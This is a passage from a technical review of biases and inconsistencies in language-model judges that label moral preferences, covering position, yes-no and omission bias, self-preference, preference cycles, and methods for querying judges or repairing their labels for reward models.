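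Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). One had only the initial training on text, one was trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version was strongly biased.

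This is good evidence that chatbot training caused the biases in Llama 3.1, and Centaur's results show that further training doesn't have to cause them. But the evidence comes from only one family of models, and chatbot training has many parts. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, blames the effort to make models behave as companies and users think a good chatbot should. Raters could miss the problem because someone who sees only one question and answer may find a cautious "no" sensible, without knowing that the model also said "no" to the opposite question.

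These findings all concern models giving decisions or advice. Yes-no bias matters less for a judge that compares two written answers, but omission bias could still affect its labels if one answer advises the user to act and the other advises doing nothing.

### Order, framing and repetition

Wasson and colleagues point out that people's moral judgments also change with wording and the order of scenarios. They consider it unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models.

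People and judge models are hard to compare here because "order effect" can mean two things. For people, it often means that the order of separate cases changes their answers. Someone who has just refused to push a man off a footbridge may then be less willing to divert a trolley, perhaps to be consistent. A judge model normally sees each pair in a fresh prompt, so earlier pairs can't affect its answer. The other meaning is position bias, where the order of two options within a single question changes the answer. To measure position bias in people, researchers would need to show them the same pair of moral options in both orders, preferably far enough apart that they had forgotten their earlier answer.

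Some models respond so strongly to the order or labels of the options that it is hard to imagine a person doing the same. In Wasson and colleagues' study, swapping the options could almost completely reverse a model's ranking of the seven principles, and Oh and Demberg reversed most of Llama 2 7B's apparent moral preferences just by relabelling the options. These are extreme cases, so it would be unfair to compare them with an average person.

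Even when people and models get identical prompts, the layout of a question may affect their answers differently. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact wording, options and rating scales that people had received in earlier studies. The paper acknowledges that the models may still have favoured some options because of their position or label. If they did, the layout might explain why a model agreed or disagreed with people on one version of a question.

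With framing, it is also unclear what counts as a mistake. In *A moral Turing test*, 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 answered the same moral dilemmas. People are typically more willing to sacrifice one person for several when the act is impersonal, such as diverting a trolley, than when they must push someone with their own hands. The models showed the same pattern. The paper calls this a framing effect, but many people think that pushing a man to his death is worse than diverting a trolley. If they are right, people and models are both responding to a moral difference.

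People can contradict themselves when only the method of asking changes. *Moral preference reversals (2024)* found that moral judgments about sacrificial dilemmas can fully reverse from one task to another. It concludes that people at least sometimes construct a moral judgment to suit the task, as they do with consumer preferences, instead of recalling a view they already hold. This seems very similar to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that asking language models for the explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts. But knowing that people's judgments can reverse doesn't tell us how often they do, so it can't show whether people or models are more consistent.

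The repetition test also differs between people and models, even though it seems like the easiest one to compare. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) observes that people often treat stability as a signature feature of moral judgment, although researchers had done little focused work to test this. Rehren compared how stable people's judgments about sacrificial dilemmas were with how stable their answers to two moral questionnaires were.

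When a person answers the same question twice, memory can make the answers agree even if they have no settled view. Waiting longer between the questions lets the memory fade, but it also gives the person more time to change their mind for a good reason. A language model given the same prompt in a new conversation can't remember its earlier answer or change its mind in between. Its repeated answers differ only because of randomness in how it picks words, so identical answers at temperature 0 aren't evidence that the model holds its views more firmly than a person who wavers.

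### Favouring one's own text

A fair test of self-preference in people would have them write moral arguments and later judge these against equally good arguments by others, without knowing who wrote which. Most people would recognise their own work, and unlike a judge model, they might also want it to win. Removing the names would therefore hide authorship less well from people than from models.

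The second part of *A moral Turing test* examines a related question that is easier to test, which is how people's beliefs about the source of a moral judgment affect their agreement with it. The researchers showed 153 other people moral judgments from humans and GPT-3.5 and asked whether each came from a human or an AI. This resembles the experiment in which Chae and colleagues labelled a selection as a judge's own or another model's. But a person who favours human answers over AI ones is favouring a group rather than their own writing, so we can't use the Turing test study to judge whether people or models have more self-preference.

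### Fault by fault

The table compares the faults only as far as these studies allow. None of the faults is clearly unique to models. Yes-no bias comes closest, but people showed a small gap on the same questions and tend to say "yes" to other questions.

| Fault | Evidence on people | Evidence on language models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles among moral principles | All 28 people fitted both transitive models | 4 of 5 models did after pooling | Similar, except perhaps for Llama 4 |
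| Cycles in non-moral comparisons | 4% of triples, for motives | 4.0% to 8.5%, for general answers | Similar, on different material |
| Omission bias | Present in moral dilemmas | Stronger in the four models tested alongside people | Larger in models |
| Yes-no bias | 4.6 points on everyday disputes | 9.8 to 33.7 points on the same disputes, with a wider range in newer models | Larger in the models tested alongside people |
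| Verdict attachment | An ordinary yes-no test can't reveal it | Up to +0.42 | Not comparable |
| Personal and impersonal harm | People resist personal harm more | GPT-3.5 shows the same pattern | Similar, if it is a fault at all |
| Position bias | Most often concerns the order of separate cases | Concerns two options in one prompt | Not comparable |
| Changes of wording or task | Judgments can fully reverse between tasks | Changing the layout changed about 23% of verdicts | Not comparable |
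| Repetition | Depends on memory and real changes of mind | Depends on random word choice | Not comparable |
| Self-preference | People usually recognise their own work | Varies by judge and task | Not comparable |

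## Which inconsistencies disappear when the judge is asked differently?

People aren't clearly more consistent than language models, so a developer who finds inconsistent labels may do better to change the questions than to replace the judge. The table lists the main ways to do this while collecting labels. Costs are per pair of answers unless otherwise noted.

| Remedy | Queries | Fault it removes | Fault it leaves |
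|---|---|---|---|
| Average both orders | 2 | A pull toward one position | Preferences for length or style |
| Record order flips as ties | 2 | Winners that depend on the order | Lost preferences on the flipped pairs |
| Use several wordings, in both orders | 2 per wording | Quirks of one phrasing | Any bias the wordings share |
| Use neutral labels and opposite questions | 8 per yes-or-no verdict | Pulls toward a word, a position or the affirmative verdict | Sensitivity to how the case is told |
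| Disguise the author | 2, plus 2 rewrites | Some self-preference | Shared errors and moral views |
| Use a panel of judges, in both orders | 2 per judge | Quirks of one judge | Faults the judges share |
| Score each answer alone | 2 | Position bias and cycles | Small differences between answers |
| Ask for a decision in free text and have another model transcribe it, in both orders | 4 | Pulls toward printed answer options | Biases about the content |

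Most of the evidence comes from general answer grading. Huang's experiments are the main exception, because they used moral dilemmas.

### Averaging both orders

Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders. Averaging the log-odds instead completely cancels a constant position bias. If the content of the answers adds u to the log-odds in A's favour and coming first adds k, the log-odds for A are u + k when A comes first and u − k when it comes second, which average to u.

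Averaging a judge's results over both orders of a pair cancels position bias only if the bias is the same in both orders. The bias can differ between pairs, so averaging still works if a judge favours the first of two good answers and the second of two poor ones. It also cancels a preference for the letter A if the first answer always carries that letter.

However, averaging the two orders can hide a preference when the pull toward the first answer is very strong. If u is 0.2 and k is 5, the judge chooses A with probability 0.995 when A comes first and 0.008 when it comes second. These average to 0.501, although the judge would choose A 55% of the time if order had no effect. Averaging the log-odds recovers the 55%, but only if the developer has precise probabilities. With just one verdict from each order, the developer will almost always get one vote for each answer. Even the temperature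 test, which samples many verdicts, would need about 7,000 draws in each order to detect this preference.

Averaging also can't fix a judge that rewards the wrong qualities. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT score each pair of answers twice, with the positions swapped, and averaged the scores. Human checkers agreed with the resulting labels on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, about what guessing would achieve. The judge tended to reward detail and style over correctness, whichever answer came first.

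### Recording order flips as ties

A developer who wants hard labels can record a winner only when the judge picks the same option in both orders, and call every other pair a tie. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, notes that this filters out unstable verdicts without resolving them. One Qwen judge reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the images were swapped, compared with 10.5% when the researchers repeated the same query. The rule would therefore discard most of that judge's verdicts.

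In *Judging the Judges* (2026), recording flipped verdicts as ties raised Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, but the gains for three other models were small and not statistically significant. On adversarial pairs, where one answer follows the instructions and the other only looks better, this rule lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points because it threw out correct verdicts. A prompt that asked for reasoning and included a scoring guide produced fewer flips, and therefore fewer ties.

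*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares two ways to combine a judge's verdicts when it sees the same pair of answers in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B chose between A, B and tie on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. When its most likely choice was taken in each order and the two choices were then combined, it was right 56.7% of the time. When the probabilities were combined first and the most likely choice was taken afterward, it was right 73.1% of the time. The two methods can differ only on pairs where the verdict flips with the order, so the probabilities on those pairs must often have favored the better answer. GPT-4o, which flipped less, gained at most one point from combining the probabilities first.

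The researchers also counted violations of transitivity on MT-Bench, this time without a tie option in the prompt.

| Judge | Likeliest answer in each order, then combined | Average of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no written reasoning | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, written reasoning | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no written reasoning | 21.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, written reasoning | 23.4% | 4.0% |

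Some violations in the middle column are not cycles, because ties can break transitivity too. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40 in the two orders, B to C with the same probabilities, and A to C with 0.85 and 0.55. Recording flips as ties makes A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C. Averaging the two orders instead gives 0.55, 0.55 and 0.70, which fit the ranking A, B, C. Some of the improvement therefore comes from removing artificial ties. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the right-hand column uses probabilities and merges the orders earlier.

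Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on moral items. The probabilities that Wasson and colleagues published would allow it without any new queries.

### Repeating and rewording the question

Repeating a prompt reduces noise, but most repeats return the same verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran each comparison ten times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. All ten verdicts agreed on 76% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge and the order, and the overall flip rate was between 3% and 8%.

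Pairs of similarly good answers need many more repeats. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose 29 such pairs, including two about ethics, and asked two small GPT models about each pair 50 times. On average, 11 repeats were needed for the majority to have a 95% probability of matching the 50-repeat result. The order of the answers varied randomly between repeats, so some of the 11 were needed to balance out position bias. If the provider makes the model's output probabilities available, reading them in both orders balances out this bias with two queries.

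Repeating a prompt can't show whether a different wording would change the majority verdict. When Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the questions, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of cases.

A developer can test for this by using two wordings in both orders, which takes four queries. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to read a result of two votes each:

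- If all four verdicts pick the answer shown first, or all four pick the one shown second, position decided the result.
- If each wording picks the same answer in both orders, but the two wordings pick different answers, the wording decided it.

Position bias and a split between wordings both average to 0.5, but they call for different responses. Position bias is a fault in the judge, whereas a split between wordings may mean that the two versions of the principle aren't equivalent. A developer should therefore keep the separate verdicts as well as the average. Adding wordings makes the label depend less on any one of them, but it can't correct a bias that they all trigger, such as a preference for apologetic answers.

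### Neutral labels and hidden authors

For a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer, a developer can adapt Huang's eight prompts, which combine neutral labels with opposite questions. The two questions could be whether the answer breaches a principle and whether it complies. Averaging the support for one side across all eight prompts also cancels verdict attachment, which neutral labels alone would not remove.

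When a judge compares two answers, swapping their order is usually enough. Varying the letters and positions separately would take four queries instead of two. It would show which one caused a bias, but it wouldn't improve the average.

Leaving out the authors' names is easy, but a judge may still recognise its own style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference. When they removed more of the stylistic differences between the answers, self-preference came back. They suggest that judges can recognise their own text at several levels of meaning, so changing its surface features isn't enough.

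Replacing words with synonyms is also risky in moral text. A rewriting program may treat "killed", "put down" and "let die" as interchangeable, but they can describe different acts. Choosing a judge from a model family that wrote neither answer is safer and takes no extra queries, but the judge may still favour an answer that shares its moral view.

### Panels of judges

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) combined ratings of sentiment and toxicity from up to five judges. Adding a second judge reduced bias the most, and judges beyond the third brought little further benefit. Panels that also varied the prompt and rating scale had less bias than panels that varied only the model.

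The gains level off because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges supplied only about two independent votes, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make their errors independent.

A panel's verdicts also depend on which judges are in it. Judges from all four model families in *Who Judges Matters* favoured their own family's answers, so a panel of two Qwen judges and one Llama judge would tend to favour Qwen's answers.

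Panels can even add cycles, because the majority verdicts of three consistent judges can form one, just as three conflicting principles can.

### Scoring each answer alone

If a judge scores one answer at a time, there is no order to swap, and the scores always produce a ranking. Scoring two answers takes two queries, the same number as comparing them in both orders. Scoring nine answers takes nine queries instead of the 72 needed to compare every pair in both orders.

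Style also seems to sway separate scores less than direct comparisons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and rewrote the one the judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open models switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the pair, even when verdicts from both answer orders were combined, but in 9% when they scored each answer separately. In a second experiment, where both answers followed the instructions equally well, separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of pairs, while direct comparisons tied on 2% to 7%.

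But scores also produce ties when one answer is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. In direct comparisons of the 3,662 tied pairs where the study's reference measure preferred one answer, GPT-5 nearly always named a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. Some of the stability that Tripathi and colleagues found may therefore come from scores too coarse to reflect a small change.

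Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, correctly breaks many of the ties that occur when only the most likely score is used. Wang and colleagues had models score answers on a nine-point scale without written reasoning. Using the most likely score, GPT-4o tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama 3.1 8B on 35%. The average score picked the right winner on about 70% of those ties. GPT-4o was still more accurate when it compared answers directly (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%). Llama was more accurate when it scored them separately (79.3%) than in its best result from direct comparison (76.8%).

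Scoring each answer separately can hide a conflict between moral principles that pairwise comparisons would expose as a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The scores still rank the answers, but the ranking depends on weights for each principle that nobody chose or can see.

### Asking the judge to reason

Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning usually made pairwise verdicts more accurate. On MT-Bench, with averaged probabilities, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.3% for GPT-4o and from 76.5% to 80.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The exception was GPT-4o on RewardBench, where accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.6%.

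Reasoning also made the verdicts less transitive, though for GPT-4o the share of intransitive triples rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. A likely cause is that reasoning pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1. When GPT-4o reasoned first on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its verdict probabilities fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. If such a judge changes its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped, the two results average to almost exactly 0.5, and a trivial difference determines which answer comes out ahead.

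On moral dilemmas, Huang found that reasoning reduced some biases and left others alone. In the table, values closer to zero are better.

| Model and bias | No reasoning | Most reasoning tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparent yes-no bias | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, position | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer word | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, apparent yes-no bias | +0.01 | +0.11 |
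| GPT-5.6-Luna, apparent yes-no bias | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, verdict attachment | +0.42 | +0.22 |

Reasoning roughly halved Luna's verdict attachment, but its apparent bias alone would not show any effect. GPT-5.4-mini got worse with reasoning, and its bias was even higher, at +0.19, with only a small amount of it.

Requesting reasoning doesn't guarantee that the model will reason. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls. A developer who relies on this remedy needs to check how much reasoning the model did.

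### Letting the judge answer in its own words

Huang also removed the answer options. The model received a dilemma and two possible courses of action, then wrote its decision in free text. A second model recorded which course the first had chosen, or that it had made no clear commitment.

Two families of transcribing models agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both classified. All 159 disagreements were about whether the response committed to a decision, and the two families never recorded opposite decisions in the 22,471 cases where both found a commitment. Changing the order of the transcriber's options reversed none of the 2,257 committed verdicts.

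This shows that the models stated their decisions clearly, but not that the decisions were stable or right. Huang therefore compared the free-text decisions with graded ratings, which came from asking in 24 different forms how acceptable each course of action was. The median correlation across the model configurations was 0.87. That is high, but it would be the same if free text made a model more cautious by the same amount on every dilemma. The correlation between the free-text decisions and Huang's balanced yes-or-no questions was also 0.87, and free text takes only two queries per decision.

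It is unclear how well Huang's method would work for comparing two long answers. Huang's dilemmas were short and familiar, and each offered two distinct acts. A judge of two long answers has to find the morally relevant passages and weigh several differences. It may find one answer more honest and the other kinder, so it would probably commit to a choice less often. It would also have to refer to the answers by terms such as "the first response", which brings back the labels and positions that the method avoids. The transcriber would still record any preference the judge had for length, apologies or its own style.

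### A procedure for one moral comparison

Take two answers from the driving example: A, the blunt list of the father's mistakes, and B, the suggestion to involve his doctor. The developer wants to know which treats the father with more respect. A reasonable procedure, which nobody has tested as a whole, combines the cheaper remedies and saves free text for disputed cases:

1. Write two versions of the principle and have a person confirm that they mean the same thing.
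2. Choose two judges from different model families, neither of which wrote either answer. Leave out the authors' names.
3. Ask each judge for a verdict under each wording and in each order, without written reasoning, and record the probabilities. This takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 queries.
4. For each judge and wording, average the log-odds over the two orders and convert the result back to a probability.
5. If all four results favour the same answer, store their average as a soft label and stop.
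6. Otherwise, ask each judge to explain its decision in free text, once in each order, and have a third model transcribe the four decisions. This takes another 8 queries.
7. If all four decisions name the same answer, store a cautious label of 0.60 for it, the cap that Bai and colleagues used after reasoning. If they don't, store 0.50 and refer the pair to the people who wrote the constitution.

Here is how the first eight queries might turn out.

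| Judge and wording | Probability of B when B comes first | Probability of B when B comes second | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, wording 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Judge 1, wording 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Judge 2, wording 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Judge 2, wording 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

All four results favour B, so the developer stores a label of 0.69 after eight queries. Judge 1 flipped under the second wording, and a rule that recorded flips as ties would have discarded its slight preference for B.

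A disputed pair takes 16 queries. If 30% of pairs were disputed, the average would be 10.4 queries per pair, and labelling as many pairs as Bai and colleagues did for harmlessness would take about 1.9 million queries instead of 182,831. A judge whose provider hides the probabilities would need more queries, because drawing five verdicts per prompt would raise its share of the first stage from 4 queries to 20.

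Cost may be a smaller concern than the number of queries suggests. Li and colleagues paid ¥0.32 for ChatGPT to label the nine answers to one prompt, while three human annotators cost ¥6.3 for a single pair. If the ¥0.32 covered all 36 pairs in both orders, 16 queries at the same price would cost about ¥0.07. Stronger judges and longer answers would cost more, but the developer could start with one judge and one wording in both orders, and pay for the other six queries only when the result is close. However, the developer would then never run those extra queries when the first judge is confidently wrong in both orders.

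## Can inconsistent labels or judges be repaired afterwards?

The remedies described so far all require new queries. A developer who already has a large set of labels may prefer to correct them, or to fit a reward model that tolerates their contradictions. The developer could also train the judge to be more consistent before it labels anything else.

### What inconsistent labels do to a reward model

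When a developer randomizes the order of the answers, position bias makes a judge's preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose a judge would choose the better of two answers 90% of the time if order had no effect, but 18% of its labels depend only on position. The better answer wins about 83% of comparisons (0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.50). The gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.57, but the better answer still scores higher.

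This noise doesn't reverse any preference on average, so more labels can make up for it. It moves every preference 18% closer to 0.50, so a developer would need about 50% more labels to detect a slight preference as reliably as without the noise.

Showing the answers in a fixed order does more damage. If rewritten answers always come second and the 18% of labels that follow position all go to the first answer, a rewrite that should win 60% of the time wins only 49%. This error can't be detected from the stored labels, because a bias toward the first position and a bias against rewrites would produce the same labels.

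The developer can separate the two by rerunning a sample of the pairs in reverse order, estimating the judge's position effect, and subtracting it from the remaining labels. *BayesJudge* estimates this effect from swapped pairs of summaries. The estimate was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative number means the judge favors the second summary. If these figures are log-odds and Haiku gives the first summary a probability of 0.30, the corrected probability is 0.82. A correction that large has more effect on the label than the judge's own verdict. The correction will also be wrong for many pairs if the position effect varies with the quality of the answers, as Yin and colleagues found.

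A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.70. Each answer then averages 0.70 + 0.30 = 1 win in its two comparisons. Fitting the model makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number, so all three answers get the same score. The model learns no preference among them, even though the judge preferred one answer 70% of the time in every pair.

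Cycles and order flips may largely have the same cause. Brocai and Becker found that judges with more order flips on school texts also had more cycles (correlation 0.93), and they attribute most cycles to the same indecision that causes the flips. A judge's cycle rate did not reliably predict how accurate its final ranking was. If these findings also hold for moral comparisons, a developer should deal with order flips before trying to repair cycles.

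### Repairing a cycle with a graph

Most repair methods treat the labels as a graph in which each answer is a point and each verdict is an arrow from the winner to the loser. An arrow's weight is the judge's margin, which is the winner's probability minus the loser's. The arrows fit a ranking if they contain no loop. When there is a loop, the method looks for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight that can be removed or reversed to leave no loops.

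Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.90, B to C with 0.80, and C to A with 0.55. The margins are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10. Removing the arrow from C to A discards a margin of only 0.10 and leaves the ranking A, B, C. Reversing that arrow gives the same ranking, but the two repairs lead to quite different reward models. The table shows the probabilities a fitted Bradley-Terry model would imply.

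| Preference | Judge's label | No repair | C–A verdict removed | C–A verdict reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| A over C | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The model ranks the answers A, B, C even without repair, so the repair changes only the strength of the preferences. Removing the weak verdict preserves the two strong ones exactly, but it makes the model almost certain that A beats C, although the judge slightly preferred C. Reversing the weak verdict adds a label that the judge never gave.

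Sometimes the repair does change the ranking. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55 around the same cycle, the smallest repair still gives A, B, C. The unrepaired model ranks them A, C, B, because B loses to A with probability 0.95, which lowers its score below C's.

If all three probabilities are 0.70, each arrow has a margin of 0.40, so removing any one arrow discards the same margin. Depending on which arrow is removed, the ranking becomes A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. The labels give no reason to prefer any of these rankings.

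The choice can still matter morally. In the example of the father who should stop driving, conflicting principles produced an evenly balanced cycle, and the three possible repairs are the rankings by honesty, kindness and helpfulness. If a program breaks the tie by the order in which it stored the answers, that order determines which principle takes priority.

Larger sets of answers give the method more evidence about which verdict to remove. For example, if a single verdict ranking the worst of eight answers above the best creates six cycles, removing it eliminates all six, while removing any other verdict eliminates at most one.

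### Four methods and their results

In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined several judges' comparisons before removing any arrows. They had Qwen2-72B write ten answers to each question in five sets of tasks, including code, mathematics and general instructions. Three small models compared the answers in pairs. The researchers added up the models' margins, removed a set of arrows with a small total margin, and chose the answer at the top of the resulting ranking.

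Combining the three judges raised the average score more than removing cycles did. The best single judge averaged 52.7, while the combined graph averaged 54.9 with its cycles left in and 56.1 with them removed. Hu and colleagues also prove that, given enough judges, their method recovers the true ranking with high probability if the judges err independently and each is wrong on fewer than half of the pairs. Real judges share many of their errors, so the proof offers limited reassurance.

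*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the repair during reinforcement learning. For each request, the assistant writes several answers and a judge compares every pair. The method approximately ranks the answers based on their wins and losses, then removes the verdicts that contradict this ranking. An answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on 1,000 chat requests and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests for chatbots. It scored 52.9, versus 51.6 when the reward was the plain win rate. They ran the training five times for each method, and scores varied by about one point between runs. By a simple test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. The method also beat the win rate by 0.8 to 1.7 points under all four versions of the judge's prompt they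 tried, so a small real gain is plausible.

Removing randomly chosen verdicts from the cycles gave 51.6, no gain over the win rate, and reversing verdicts gave 51.0. Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that discarding a doubtful verdict is safer than reversing it. That is sensible advice, though these differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

The method records only which answer won, so it treats a verdict at 0.90 the same as one at 0.55. Given only the three answers in the worked example, it would have no basis for choosing a repair, because each answer has one win and one loss. It would still assign rewards of 1, 0 and −1, which imply a clear ranking.

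*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cleans one judge's labels and then uses them to train another judge. Qwen2.5-Max compared pairs of answers to general instructions, with each pair shown in both orders. Within each group of answers connected by cycles, the researchers ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with this ranking. They treated answers with equal wins as tied. When three answers form a cycle with one win each, this rule discards all three verdicts, which seems better for a moral conflict than choosing a ranking arbitrarily.

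The cleaning removed about 20% of the labels. Small Qwen judges trained on the rest had 50.5% of answers in tangled groups, compared with 64.3% for judges trained on all the labels. Removing a random 20% had little effect. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 2% of moral triples that formed cycles, because Yu and colleagues count an order flip as a tie, with arrows in both directions. One flip between the best and worst of seven answers can therefore put all seven in a tangled group.

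The cleaning also discards at least one of the two verdicts whenever the original judge changed its answer after the order was swapped. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on fewer position-driven labels rather than from removing cycles. Agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 67.1%, on about 650 questions. Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts were more tangled (68.0%) than those of the judges trained on its cleaned labels, but it agreed with people slightly more often (68.9%).

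*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes REPAIR, a method that replaces all the labels. It ranks answers by their wins minus losses, divided by their number of comparisons, and then generates new labels from that ranking. The researchers reversed 10% of a set of human comparisons of summaries and trained Llama 3 8B as a judge on either the damaged labels or the repaired ones.

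Before this training, 81.1% of sets of five summaries contained no cycle. Training on the damaged labels raised this to 91.9%, and training on the repaired labels raised it to 95.4%. Training on human comparisons, even damaged ones, therefore produced most of the improvement. The repair also doubled the number of labels, which may explain some of the remaining difference. Agreement with people was 70.3% after training on the damaged labels and 70.1% after training on the repaired ones.

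Liu, Guo and colleagues also tested whether the judge reversed its answer when they asked which summary was worse instead of which was better. Training on the repaired labels did not improve this kind of consistency. The judge reversed its answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% after training on the damaged labels. Adding examples of the reversed question raised this to 87.9%.

| Method | Material | Measure | Without repair | With repair |
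|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Code, mathematics, general tasks | Score of the chosen answers | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| *Voting with the Graph* | General chat requests | Arena-Hard score of the trained assistant | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| *ELSPR* | General instructions | Answers in tangled groups | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| *ELSPR* | General instructions | Agreement with people | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| REPAIR | News and forum summaries | Sets of five without a cycle | 91.9% | 95.4% |
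| REPAIR | News and forum summaries | Agreement with people | 70.3% | 70.1% |

Measures of consistency improved much more than measures of quality, as one would expect if most cycles involve close pairs, where either verdict does little harm.

None of these four tests used moral comparisons. One prompt in *Voting with the Graph* told the judge to put safety and harmlessness first, but the requests were ordinary and the tests measured general ability.

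### When the repair removes the wrong thing

Each method assumes that a cycle contains a mistake. In simulations by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 85% of the verdicts their method removed were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulations start with a true ranking and add independent random errors, so they can't show whether real cycles arise that way. The researchers acknowledge that different answers can be better in different respects, and that their method may then delete valid preferences.

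A low cycle rate is also a poor reason to choose a judge's prompt. Among the four prompts that Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared, the most accurate one produced the most cycles. With that prompt, the judge was right on 85.7% of pairs and formed cycles on 6.7% of questions, compared with 76.8% and 2.3% for the least accurate prompt. The least accurate prompt was more cautious and led the judge to call more ties, which left fewer verdicts that could contradict one another.

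Graph repair removes cycles, so it can't correct a bias that produces a ranking without any. Wasson and colleagues got nearly opposite moral rankings from some models by swapping the options. Neither option order produced a cycle, so repair would leave those rankings unchanged. If the developer combined the judgments from both orders before repair, most of the margins would shrink toward zero, and the graph would correctly show almost no preference.

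### Reward models that allow cycles

A developer can also keep the cycle and use a more flexible reward model. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) divides preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that forms a cycle. For three options, the cyclic part is the average margin around the cycle. In the worked example, the margins are 0.80 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C, and 0.10 for C over A, so the average is 0.50. Subtracting it leaves 0.30 for A over B, 0.10 for B over C, and -0.40 for C over A, which is the same as 0.40 for A over C. These margins are consistent with a single score for each answer.

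When all three margins are 0.40, the circular part is 0.40 and nothing is left for a ranking. Preferences can also have a circular part without forming a cycle. If the judge had preferred A to C with probability 0.55, its verdicts would have fitted the ranking A, B, C, but the circular part would still have been 0.43.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each answer by several numbers instead of one score. A function compares the numbers for two answers, and swapping the answers reverses the sign of the result. This permits cycles. For example, three answers could sit at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on a clock face, with each beating any answer less than half a turn clockwise from it. The answer at 12 then beats the one at 4, which beats the one at 8, which beats the one at 12. A model with a single score per answer can match at most two of these three verdicts.

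*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) models the ranking part of a preference separately from the circular part, so that a developer can keep the two distinct. In the paper's tests, the model could predict cyclic preferences constructed from a dataset of general AI feedback.

Even if a model can represent a cycle, the developer still has to decide what the assistant should do, because every answer in the cycle loses to another. One possible target, taken from game theory, is a mixture of answers that no single answer beats more than half the time. For an evenly balanced cycle of three answers, the assistant would give each one a third of the time. In the driving example, a third of users would receive the letter that invents a new law, even if the designers would never have chosen it. A flexible model can also fit cycles that came from noise. Such a model is therefore most useful when a developer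 has good evidence that the cycle is real and doesn't want to impose an order of priority.

### Training a judge to be consistent

The strongest recent results come from training that rewards correct verdicts as well as consistent ones. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge in three stages. The judge first learned from example judgments to apply written criteria, then learned to prefer unbiased verdicts over ones influenced by order, length or formatting. In the last stage, it was rewarded when its separate scores for two answers were compatible with its direct comparison of them.

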